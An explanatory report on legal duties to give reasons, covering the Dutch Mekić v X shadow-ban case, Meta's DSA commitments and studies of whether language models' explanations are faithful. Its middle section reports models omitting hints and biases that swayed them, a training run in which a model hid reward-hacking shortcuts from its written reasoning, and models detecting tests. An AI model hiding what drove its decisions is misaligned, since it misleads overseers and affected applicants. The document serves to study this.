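Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, had a paid account on X. In October 2023 he posted a link to a news article about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. X's software flagged the post as possible child sexual exploitation, and X restricted his whole account. His posts disappeared from search results and from the timelines of people who didn't follow him, and his name no longer came up as a suggestion. Users call this a shadow ban because the platform doesn't tell the person affected, and Mekić learned of it from other users.

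He brought a case himself under the European Small Claims Procedure, which covers cross-border claims of up to €5,000. X argued that it had explained the restriction in three messages. In its July 2024 ruling, the Court of Amsterdam (2024) compared each of them with Article 17:

| Message | What it told him | What the court found |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2023 | A specialist would review his request and might reply "in select cases" | None of the required information |
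| 14 November 2023 | X's software may restrict posts that could be linked to child sexual exploitation | Far too general, and X couldn't prove that he had received it |
| 12 January 2024 | Which post had triggered the restriction, that it hadn't broken X's rules, and that X had lifted the restriction | Incomplete, because it left out the extent of the restriction and how to contest it |

The November message describes a policy that could apply to any number of users, but the January letter from X's lawyer names a particular post. Anyone who read that post could see that it criticised a law and contained nothing abusive. If X had named the post in October, Mekić could have pointed out the mistake at once.

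X also argued that requiring such notices from it would be disproportionate. The court replied that X had given no evidence for this and couldn't use the number of posts on its platform as an excuse, since the Act requires more of large platforms.

The court concluded that X had breached Article 17, but it refused to make a formal declaration or order a proper statement of reasons. By then Mekić knew why X had restricted him, and he had claimed no harm from the breach. He also no longer needed X to tell him how to contest the decision, because he had already gone to court. This reasoning makes Article 17 hard for an individual to enforce, because a platform can withhold its reasons until the user sues and then supply them during the case, leaving the court with nothing to order.

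Mekić did win on other grounds. The court held that X had broken its contract with him and awarded him $1.87 of his subscription fee plus €162.43 in costs. It also ordered X to give him an effective point of contact, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, believes this was the first ruling on shadow banning under Article 17 and the first award of damages under the Act, though the court based the award on the contract.

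X told the court that rulings in this procedure can't be appealed. Mekić had also brought a case under the GDPR, asking for the data X held about him. The day before the small claims ruling, the Amsterdam District Court ordered X to comply or pay €4,000 a day, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. X released notes from its internal moderation system but blacked out large parts, claiming they contained trade secrets. It also appealed.

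The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes and decided section by section what X could withhold. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that the court rejected most of X's claims. X couldn't explain, for example, how showing Mekić the labels its software had given him would help anyone evade moderation. The court let X withhold employees' names. It also let X withhold the exact times of automated actions, because bot operators could use them to learn how quickly X reacts.

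The Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026, two and a half years after the restriction, and X had to comply immediately. The Dutch justice ministry's answers to questions in parliament, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* (van Bruggen, 2026), describe the decision as an application of existing law rather than a new interpretation. Few users would fight for that long, but Mekić gained access to records made while X was restricting him. Those records are much better evidence of the cause than a letter X's lawyer wrote three months later.

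Regulators could bring such cases on behalf of everyone affected. But the Dutch regulator declined to act on Mekić's complaint, partly because he was already in court, according to the members of parliament who questioned the government.

### Meta's commitments and the quality of the data

The European Commission, which can act directly against very large platforms, preliminarily found in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, because users could neither explain why they disagreed nor attach evidence. If that finding is right, a successful appeal on Facebook usually meant that Meta had reversed its decision after a second look, without hearing any argument from the user. A better statement of reasons would have made little difference to users who couldn't respond to it.

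Meta offered to change this, and on 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promises legally binding (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to carry them out. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users will get a text box for their explanation and can attach up to three files. Meta will also let people report illegal content in two clicks, instead of 11 to 20.

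These changes will help users who know what to argue. The owner of the surgical photograph could attach a letter from her hospital if she knew Meta had removed the picture for nudity. But the commitments cover complaints and reports, and don't require Meta to write more specific reasons.

It is also unclear who will read the evidence. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org (Stroebele Romero, 2026), Martha Dimitratou calls on Meta to explain who will review the attachments and how much of the review will be automated. Her organisation, Repro Uncensored, has documented more than 700 cases of online censorship across Europe this year. The Commission told the site that closing this part of its investigation did not mean it had found Meta fully compliant with the rules on reporting content. Meta could publish the success rates of appeals with and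 without an explanation. A fairer test would give the text box to a random half of users first, during the four months Meta has to introduce it.

On 2 December the Commission met very large platforms, search engines and national regulators to discuss the database and the transparency reports. According to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026), they talked about category labels, data quality and inconsistencies between the two sources. The Commission insists that the data must be "complete, accurate and comparable", and the participants said they were willing to cooperate. The Commission announced no deadline for correcting the figures.

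Trujillo and colleagues want software to check every transparency report against the official template before publication. That would catch platforms that give figures by country instead of by language, but not YouTube's missing statements, because a correctly formatted report can still contain a total that differs from the one in the database. To find the missing statements, the Commission would have to compare the totals and ask YouTube where the other 29.8 million are.

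## Experiments on whether a language model's stated reasons match what drove its decision

Researchers can rerun a language model's decision thousands of times with one detail changed, which outsiders can't do with a platform's decision to delete a post. They give the model a loan application and a copy with one sentence altered, then compare the decisions and the reasons. The same model can decide both versions if it starts afresh each time. Liu had to give the two versions of a case to different judges, because a judge who saw both would notice the difference.

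### Reasons before and after the decision

A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. If the model writes a chain of thought before deciding, its decision depends partly on that text. An explanation written after the decision cannot affect it. In many systems, the model works through the case in a chain of thought, decides, and then writes a separate explanation for the user.

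An explanation may not be faithful even if the model writes it before deciding, because the whole application is still in the model's input when it decides, including any facts that the chain of thought never mentions.

Earlier studies suggested that models' explanations are plausible, meaning that they convince a reader. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that it is unclear whether they are also faithful, meaning that they represent what the model computed. Nobody can establish faithfulness by reading a refusal letter or checking it against the file. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of résumé screening, checks whether a model's reasons agree with the résumé, but acknowledges that this doesn't show whether the reasons are faithful.

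*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. It is *incomplete* if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and *unsound* if it cites one that didn't. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to say whether an intelligent, compassionate man of 54 or a woman of 26 who enjoys helping people and solves problems well is better qualified to be a nurse. The answer favours the woman by 74 percent to 26. If the model cites only her problem-solving, but her sex also counted in her favour, the explanation is incomplete. If her problem-solving made no difference, the explanation is also unsound.

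### Planting a cue

Suppose a lender wants to know whether religion affects its model's decisions. It takes 1,000 loan applications and copies each one, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model decides all 2,000, and the two decisions differ in 60 pairs. The stated reasons cite religion in 6 of those pairs, so the model disclosed religion 10 percent of the time. This rate excludes the other 940 pairs because nothing in them suggests that religion mattered.

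Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's stated reasons can omit something that influenced its answer. As *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts, they added text that suggested a particular answer to a question. The models' answers shifted significantly, but their chains of thought did not mention the suggestion.

Later researchers, including Chen, Benton and colleagues in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), tested reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Some of these models wrote that they saw no hint in the question even though a hint had changed their answer. *Lie to Me* (2026), however, describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, though that comparison used only one kind of hint and one general knowledge test.

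In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) studied decisions much closer to those that a duty to give reasons covers. They tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Another language model read 30 applications of each type and suggested features that might sway a decision. Software then wrote two versions of each application, one emphasising a suggested feature and one removing it.

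A feature counted as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain and the model cited it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed. The second condition was generous to the models, because even a statement that religion was "not a factor" counted as citing it.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one version and wrote in the other that his creditworthiness outweighed them. The judges in Liu and Li's experiments rationalised biased awards in a similar way.

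The hidden influences on hiring were about as large, between 2.7 and 5.1 points. The gender influences all favoured women, and the race influences all favoured Black applicants. One model also favoured Spanish-speaking candidates without citing the language as a reason, while the other six cited it too often for it to count as hidden. Shifts of this size are hard to notice in a single case, but a 3.7-point shift across a million loan applications amounts to 37,000 decisions.

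The 12.4 percent figure is hard to interpret because each version of an application got only one response, and a model may decide a borderline case differently after any small change in wording. Suppose, as an invented example, that 150 refusals became approvals when the sentence about religion was included, and 57 approvals became refusals. The net gain is 93 approvals, or 3.7 percent of 2,500. If the 57 were noise, then probably about 57 of the 150 were too, and religion accounts for only 93 of the 207 changes. A perfectly faithful model would then cite religion in about 45 percent of the changed decisions, not in all of them. Running each version several times would show how many of the explanations that omit religion are unfaithful.

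*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises another objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. Any explanation is a summary, and it can describe the main factors accurately while leaving out a minor one. This defence is reasonable when the minor factor is the tone of a cover letter, but much weaker when it is religion, because a refused applicant would want to know about even a small unlawful influence.

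The test also becomes less informative as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that crude hints now mislead the best models less often, leaving fewer changed answers to examine. They quote Anthropic's statement in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Arcuschin and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using features that occur naturally in applications.

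### Changing the factors a model cites

A tester can also start from the explanation. Suppose a model refuses a loan and cites the applicant's low income and a missed payment. The tester raises the applicant's income, changes nothing else and asks again. If the model now approves the loan, the low income was *necessary* for the refusal. The tester can also keep the low income and remove the missed payment. If the model still refuses, the low income was *sufficient*.

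The two versions of the test can give opposite answers about the same honest explanation:

| The model's actual rule | Correct either problem alone | Is each factor necessary? | Is each factor sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if income is low or a payment is missed | Still refused | No | Yes |
| Refuse only if income is low and a payment is missed | Approved | Yes | No |

Both factors drove the refusal under either rule. In the first case, a tester who checked only whether each factor was necessary would wrongly conclude that the explanation was unsound.

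Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, ran both versions at BNY, an American bank. They invented 100 clients and described each with 18 facts, such as age, income and financial goals. They asked models to choose one of 13 financial advisers for each client and name the three facts that most influenced the choice. In a second task, which resembles content moderation, models scored the risk of 100 messages to a chatbot and named the three types of risky content that mattered most. Pawar and colleagues tested eight models, counting GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort as four models.

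To measure necessity, the researchers replaced one fact at a time with a very different value, or deleted one risky passage, and ran each altered version three times. In 57.6 percent of the adviser cases, altering a fact the model hadn't cited changed its choice more often than altering the least influential of the three it had cited. The figure was 25.8 percent for risky messages, partly because each message contained only three or four risky passages, so the model could leave out at most one.

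The order in which a model cited facts gave some indication of their influence on its recommendation, but not a reliable one. Changing the first fact cited led the model to recommend a different adviser 73 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the second and 48 percent for the third. Changing the most influential fact it had not cited led to a different recommendation 70 percent of the time.

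That last figure is probably too high. With only three trials per fact, a score can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, and the highest of 15 scores tends to be inflated by chance. The three cited facts had slightly more influence on average than the three strongest uncited ones (58 against 56 percent), even though choosing the uncited facts for their high scores inflated their average.

Across all 100 clients, the facts that models cited most often also tended to influence their choices most, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. The explanations therefore give a bank a fairly good picture of how the model treats its clients as a group. An individual client sees only her own explanation, which is much less reliable.

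Agreement was weaker in the moderation task. Attempts to make a chatbot ignore its rules appeared most often in the models' explanations, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the risk score more. A platform that based its notice to a user on such an explanation might tell them to remove the wrong sentence.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton and colleagues, 2025) compared the concepts that most affected three models' answers with the concepts their explanations mentioned, on two sets of questions. Mayne and colleagues report that the study found models were less faithful on ethical issues. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) checked explanations against the model's own later answers. For example, a tester can ask a model which words in an application mattered, delete them and see whether the model can still decide.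 Faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation.

A model can also write a counterfactual explanation, for instance that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €30,000. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines such explanations, which are easy to test because the tester only has to make the change and run the model again. But to write a correct one, the model has to know what would change its decision. Mayne and co-authors argued in 2025 that models don't know this, which makes their counterfactual explanations unreliable.

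All these tests depend on the altered case being realistic. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a study of credit decisions, gives the example of changing an applicant's race but not her postcode. In a segregated city, almost nobody may have that combination, so the model's response is weak evidence of how it treats real people. The study instead compares real applicants from different groups with similar finances. This avoids unrealistic cases, but the applicants may differ in ways the data doesn't record, so the comparison can't prove that race caused a difference in the model's decisions.

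### Predicting decisions on similar cases

Schauer argued that a reason covers more cases than the one it explains. If a model's stated reason for refusing an applicant is missed payments, a reader should be able to guess how it will treat similar applicants. Researchers can test this by asking readers to predict the model's decisions on similar cases, with and without its explanation.

Suppose a reader sees only a model's decisions on 100 loan applications and correctly predicts 75 of its decisions on slightly different ones. After reading the explanations, she gets 82 right. The explanations have corrected a net 7 of her 25 mistakes, or 28 percent of the possible improvement. In general,

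share of possible improvement = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Mayne and colleagues applied this test to 18 models from five families, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, on topics such as heart disease, income and which employees were likely to leave. In most datasets, each pair came from real records that differed in at most two features, which avoids describing people who could not exist. The readers were five other language models.

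Explanations from each of the 18 models raised the readers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11 to 37 percent of the possible improvement. They helped most with predictions about diabetes (43 percent) and least with moral dilemmas (6 percent). The results were similar when the readers saw the model's chain of thought instead of the explanation it wrote for users.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether models know anything special about themselves by replacing their explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. Across the five families, the substitutes produced between 88 and 95 percent of the improvement that the models' own explanations did. For example, GPT-5 models' own explanations produced 35.9 percent of the possible improvement, and the substitutes produced 31.7 percent.

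Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remaining advantage, which is consistent and suggests that models have some knowledge of how they decide. Its small size is just as important. Most of the benefit comes from a sensible account of why someone might reach that decision, which an outsider could write. This limitation matters a great deal to an applicant who suspects that the model discriminated against her, though little to one who only wants to know what to change.

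Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five readers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on or four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that it would avoid active measures because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

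Unlike that example, most of the misleading explanations didn't seem to hide a preference about gender. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the second person's education differed from the first's, but not if their sex or race did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, rather than hiding social bias.

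This is compatible with the hidden influences that Arcuschin and colleagues found. A reader who knew everything about a model's lending criteria except a 3.7-point preference for minority religions would still predict nearly all its decisions correctly. An explanation can therefore help people predict decisions and still conceal discrimination, so a regulator who cares about both has to test for them separately.

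Randomness in a model's answers also limits scores on prediction tests. If a model gives different answers when asked the same question twice, no explanation can make it fully predictable. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a perfect reader could achieve only 78 percent of the possible improvement in prediction. The model's explanations produced 36 percent, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

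### Whether giving reasons first changes the decision

Writing reasons before deciding may have reduced an improper influence on Liu's judges. Researchers can test more directly whether a model's chain of thought affects its decision, because they can edit that reasoning. For example, they can insert a false statement that a loan applicant missed six payments, let the model continue from there and see whether it now refuses the loan.

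In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether Claude models depended on their written reasoning by cutting it short, adding mistakes and rewording it. If the answer stayed the same without the reasoning, they took this as a sign that the reasoning was an after-the-fact justification. Models' dependence on their written reasoning increased with size up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then fell in larger models.

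*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions what this measures. A capable model may answer an easy question correctly whether or not it writes out its reasoning, as an experienced loan officer can recognise a hopeless application at a glance. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

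Reasons that do affect a decision don't necessarily improve it. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on hiring in Singapore. They took 100 neutral résumés and made 4,000 versions that hinted at the candidate's ethnicity and gender through languages, hobbies and volunteering. The models favoured hints associated with Chinese and white men. The bias may have increased when they also asked the models for an explanation.

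One possible cause is the design of the tests, some of which made a model choose between two candidates. Asking for reasons may lead the model to look for a relevant difference, and if the qualifications are the same, the candidates differ only in their hobbies and languages. This is a guess, and real candidates are rarely so evenly matched. The finding is also tentative, but it is a reason to test a model's decisions with and without a request for reasons before assuming that the request is harmless.

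The bias differs in direction from the one Arcuschin and colleagues found, where models favoured women and Black applicants. The models, country and cues all differed, so neither result helps much in predicting what a particular employer's system will do. An employer would need to test the system it uses on résumés from its own applicants.

More reasoning can improve the choice of reasons. In the adviser task, Pawar and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.4 left out a fact that, by itself, was better at producing the same recommendation than the weakest fact it cited. This happened in 76 percent of cases with reasoning switched off and 40 percent at the highest setting. In the moderation task, the rate fell from 25 to 3 percent. GPT-5.4's ranking of its reasons didn't improve as steadily. Mayne and colleagues also found that more reasoning did little to make explanations more useful for prediction.

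### Grading the written reasons

Developers train models partly by grading their attempts at a task and reinforcing whatever earned a high grade. A model can sometimes get a high grade through a shortcut that doesn't do the task as intended, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In October 2026 Google described a small training run in which the grading also considered the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any model Google released.

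Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

To see what this would look like to an inspector, suppose that the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent as the signs of them:

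| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentions | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts it doesn't mention | 112 | 459 |
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |

The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, but an inspector who relied on the written reasoning would count 10 percent fewer shortcuts and might conclude that the model had improved.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the written reasoning no longer affected the grade. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout training, which is good evidence that grading the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

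A regulator could create a similar problem by scoring the wording of refusal letters, giving lenders credit for specific financial reasons and marking them down for irrelevant ones, such as the applicant's postcode. Suppose the postcode decided 100 of a lender's refusals, and 60 of those letters mention it. The lender then adjusts its model until only 10 do. Its score goes up, but the same 100 people are still refused loans because of where they live, and 50 more of them aren't told that this was the reason.

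The Gemini run is only indirect evidence for this. A regulator's score wouldn't train the model directly, and lenders might respond correctly, by removing the postcode from the model's input. But a lender that tries several models or instructions and keeps whichever scores best is selecting for wording, even if nobody intends to hide anything. Changing the letters is also usually cheaper than changing the decisions.

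The wording of rejection letters still deserves some attention, because vague letters are useless to the people who receive them. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two candidates with identical qualifications, one with a stereotypically white male name and the other with a stereotypically Black female name. A model rejects both but encourages the first to reapply once he has closed a gap in his qualifications, and tells the second only that she doesn't appear to meet the requirements. A regulator could find that difference by comparing the letters, without knowing what caused either rejection.

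To judge whether the reasons are true, the regulator would have to compare them with the model's decisions. It could keep a secret set of applications, run two versions of each through the lender's model and check whether the letters mention the features that changed the outcome. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same principle to train models, rewarding explanations that mention a factor that influenced the decision or leave out one that didn't. A lender whose model uses postcodes can improve its score under this rule by disclosing their influence or by no longer using them, and either would help applicants.

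Such a test covers only the features the regulator thinks to change and the model the lender hands over. The regulator would need to confirm that the lender uses the same model and instructions for real applicants. The secret applications would also have to look real, because Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that a model had detected it was being tested.

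## Benefit refusals explained by language models: does acting on the reason work?

Fixed rules can decide who qualifies for a benefit while a language model only writes the explanation. Hidden influences on the model then matter much less than when it decides loans or job applications, because software can work out from the rules exactly why an application failed. But the model can still give a true reason that doesn't help an applicant who acts on it.

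*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives an example from public housing in the United States. A family has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Under federal rules, either fact bars it from public housing. Gemma-4-12B, a small language model, was given the rules and the application, and explained the refusal by stating that the family's assets exceeded the limit. That was true, and the model cited the right regulation. But if the family reduces its assets below the limit and reapplies, the housing agency will refuse it again, this time because of the home.

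The first letter arguably satisfies the duty to give reasons. The regulation, as published on the legal website FindLaw, requires a housing agency to promptly notify an ineligible applicant of "the basis for such determination". The family's assets were a basis for the refusal, though not the only one.

### When a true reason is enough

Arunkumar calls an explanation *recourse-valid* if the applicant could get the same request approved by changing only the facts the explanation cites. A student refused one kind of grant may be able to get another kind of aid, but that doesn't count as recourse because it is a different request.

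In symbols, let *x* be the refused application and let *D* be the rules, which approve or refuse any application. Let Δ be the facts that the explanation *e* cites as reasons, leaving out any that define what the applicant is asking for. Then

RV(*e*) = 1 if *D*(*y*) = approve for at least one application *y* that differs from *x* only in Δ, and RV(*e*) = 0 otherwise.

A *ground* is a smallest set of facts that guarantees refusal whatever the other facts are. The family's application fails on two grounds, {assets} and {home}. If the explanation cites only the assets, the family still owns the home in every *y*, so the rules refuse every *y* and RV(*e*) is 0. If it cites both facts, the rules approve a *y* with lower assets and no home, so RV(*e*) is 1.

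In general, RV(*e*) is 1 exactly when Δ contains at least one fact from every ground. If Δ contains no fact from some ground, the facts in that ground stay the same, and they are enough for a refusal. If Δ contains a fact from every ground, the unchanged facts do not guarantee a refusal, so some change to the cited facts must lead to approval.

A ground can also combine several facts. Suppose a student's application for food aid fails on three grounds. Her income is too high, her savings are too high, and she studies at least half-time without qualifying for a student exemption. The grounds are {income}, {savings} and {enrolment, no exemption}.

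| Facts the explanation cites | Grounds it misses | Recourse-valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Savings, student status | No |
| Enrolment and lack of an exemption | Income, savings | No |
| Income and savings | Student status | No |
| Income, savings and enrolment | None | Yes |

The second explanation describes the student ground completely but still fails. The last one leaves out the exemption but works, because the applicant could study less than half-time. Explaining one ground in full is enough only if that ground shares a fact with every other ground.

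This test is generous because an explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would work, even if it doesn't mention that change. An explanation that cited every fact in the application would also pass, so Arunkumar separately measured what share of the cited facts belonged to a ground.

### Twenty models and seven sets of rules

Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs. Three cover US food aid, public housing and student aid, and four control access to computer systems. Each program uses 5 to 10 facts, few enough for software to try every combination and find every ground for refusal.

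In six of the seven systems, when a refusal has several grounds, acting on only one of them fails to reverse it in 95 to 100 percent of cases, whichever one is cited. The exception is a set of permissions for a code-sharing site, where the grounds share a fact about the user's role.

Arunkumar then drew 60 refusals from each system, half with several grounds and half with one, and collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models. Each model received the rules, the request and the decision. The standard instruction was to write two to four sentences for an internal log. Another language model listed the facts each explanation cited, and the program tested whether changing them could lead to approval. Arunkumar also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and the hand labelling and the automated method gave the same verdict 95 percent of the time.

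Five frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave recourse in 92 to 99 percent of the refusals with several grounds. Mid-sized open models, which anyone can download, ranged from 44 to 97 percent, and small ones from 23 to 70 percent. Success fell as the number of grounds rose:

| Grounds | Small open models | Small open models told to name every rule | Four open models with reasoning on | Frontier models |
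|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The last row covers only 34 refusals. The frontier models' scores also varied widely around their average of 84 percent. Three of them scored 76 percent, so the other two must have averaged about 96. When Arunkumar reran those three at high reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose to 93 percent and GPT-6 Luna to 88, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 78.

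These models were given the rules. Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model, gave recourse in 97 percent of refusals with several grounds when it had the rules and 58 percent when it didn't. In the housing cases, its rate fell from 100 to 15 percent without the rules. If an agency shows a model only the application and the outcome, the model has to guess which rules applied.

### Asking another model to check the letter

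An agency might have a second language model check each letter before sending it. Arunkumar tried this with three models, which rated 2,800 explanations each on a scale from 1 to 5. The questions included whether the stated reasons were true and whether changing exactly the facts they named would get the request approved.

The usual measure of such ratings is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse is rated higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ratings score 1, and random ratings score 0.5 on average. A judge that gives every explanation a 5 also scores 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

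| Judge | Are the reasons true? | Would acting on them work? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The question about truth did little better than chance because the judges gave 84 to 89 percent of explanations a 4 or 5. A more careful judge of truth wouldn't solve the problem, since software that checked whether each explanation cited a ground the rules had applied scored 0.49. Among 17,859 explanations that gave at least one ground in full, 37 percent were ones where an applicant who acted on the explanation would still have been refused.

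In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models justify correct decisions completely, and found a similar weakness. In one example, a model correctly rejects a claim but cites a missed deadline as the reason, overlooking a valid waiver. The better explanation is that the waiver is valid but the policy doesn't cover the claim. Someone who received the first explanation could prove the waiver and still lose. On average, 40 percent of the models' correct decisions had incomplete justifications, and the best of 17 existing evaluators scored only 0.58 at spotting them.

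Completeness and recourse are different, though. Arunkumar found that 23 percent of recourse-valid explanations were incomplete by a standard like Zhao and colleagues', as in the food-aid example that left out the exemption. Even a complete explanation gives no practical recourse if the applicant can't change the facts.

GPT-6 Luna's AUROC of 0.97 is encouraging. It means that Luna ranks explanations well, not that 97 percent of its verdicts are right, so the agency would still have to choose a rating below which it rewrites the letter. It would also need to test its chosen judge, since Qwen3.8-27B was much less reliable on the same question.

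### What improves the explanations

The most obvious remedy is to ask the model what the applicant should change. This didn't help with the three small models that Arunkumar tested in most detail. The table shows how often their explanations gave recourse when a refusal had several grounds.

| What the model received | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction | 40% | 23% | 31% |
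| Instruction to say exactly what would need to change | 34% | 25% | 29% |
| Instruction to address the applicant, at any length | 59% | 37% | 53% |
| Instruction to name every rule behind the refusal | 79% | 84% | 55% |
| The smallest change that works, computed from the rules | 90% | 79% | 58% |
| Every ground, computed from the rules | 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

Addressing the applicant helped mainly because it allowed longer answers, and it made almost no difference when answers were still limited to four sentences. Asking for every rule also made explanations longer, but for 10 of the 11 small open models it lowered the share of cited facts that belonged to a ground for refusal. An applicant might then waste effort on something that never counted against her.

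The smallest change did worse than the full list partly because the test counts only reasons, and models sometimes mentioned a necessary change as advice rather than as a reason.

Arunkumar therefore also tested the advice itself. Software read the changes each explanation proposed, made exactly those changes and ran the rules again. When the three small models had to say what should change, more than 80 percent of their explanations proposed something usable, but following it led to approval only 17 to 21 percent of the time. Even among the recourse-valid explanations, the advice worked only 59 to 64 percent of the time. An explanation can, for example, mention both the assets and the home but advise the family only about the assets.

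Explanations addressed to the applicant had the same problem. Across 13 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the advice worked as written in 8 to 56 percent of cases, while 37 to 95 percent of the explanations were recourse-valid. Nobody checked by hand how accurately the software read the proposed changes, so these figures are less certain than the others.

An applicant may not spot a ground for refusal that the explanation leaves out. Arunkumar used six language models as stand-ins for readers and asked which facts they would change after reading an explanation. When it gave one correct reason, they chose facts that covered every ground in only 1 to 4 percent of trials, compared with 11 to 96 percent, depending on the model, when it gave all the reasons. Real applicants may do better or worse, but a family may not know that owning a home affects the decision.

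### How far the results apply to real applicants

The experiment doesn't show how often real refusals have several grounds, because Arunkumar counted every combination of facts equally, however unlikely. The resulting proportions are unlike those for any real group of applicants. Under the housing rules, 2,292 of the 2,304 combinations led to refusal, and 2,204 of those refusals had more than one ground.

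Suppose instead that an agency refuses 100,000 people a year and 10 percent of them fail on exactly two grounds. At the rates in the experiment, small open models with the standard instruction would give about 4,100 of those 10,000 people an explanation that couldn't lead to approval. Frontier models would give about 100 of them such an explanation. The 10 percent figure is invented, but an agency could calculate its own by running its rules on last year's applications.

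The real rules are also more complicated than the programs. Under the definition in *Section 8 and Public Housing, and Other HUD Assisted Housing*, from the online US federal regulations (eCFR), a home's value normally counts towards the asset limit. Savings and other non-essential personal property count in full if they total more than $50,000, and not at all otherwise.

Suppose a family has a home worth $80,000 after selling costs and $90,000 in savings, for a total of $170,000. It uses $40,000 of the savings to pay off debt. The remaining $50,000 no longer counts, so its countable assets fall to $80,000. If it then sells the home, it will have $130,000 in cash, all of which counts, and will be over the limit again.

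Under eCFR's *Restriction on assistance to families based on assets*, the bar on homeowners doesn't apply to a family that is offering the property for sale. A better solution for this family would therefore be to pay off the debt and put its home on the market. A letter that named both grounds for refusal but advised the family to sell would still give poor advice.

The asset rules will affect more applicants from 1 January 2027, when the Department of Housing and Urban Development will start enforcing them at most housing agencies, according to its *Notice PIH 2026-15* (2026). The main limit will then be $109,797, adjusted for inflation, according to the *HOTMA Resident Fact Sheet* from San Diego County's housing authority.

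Sometimes nothing the applicant can change would reverse the refusal. Arunkumar treated citizenship and certain criminal convictions, among other facts, as impossible to change. On that basis, 45 to 86 percent of the refusals with several grounds under the three benefit systems left the applicant no practical recourse, although these shares also come from artificial combinations. An honest letter would make clear that reapplying is pointless, but Arunkumar didn't measure whether the models' explanations do so.

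Deciding what an applicant can't change also takes some judgement. eCFR's *Admission* permanently bars any household with a member convicted of making methamphetamine in federally assisted housing. But the same regulations let an agency require a family to exclude the person responsible as a condition of admission, so the rest of the family may have an option that the experiment ruled out.

### Checking food-aid letters against the law

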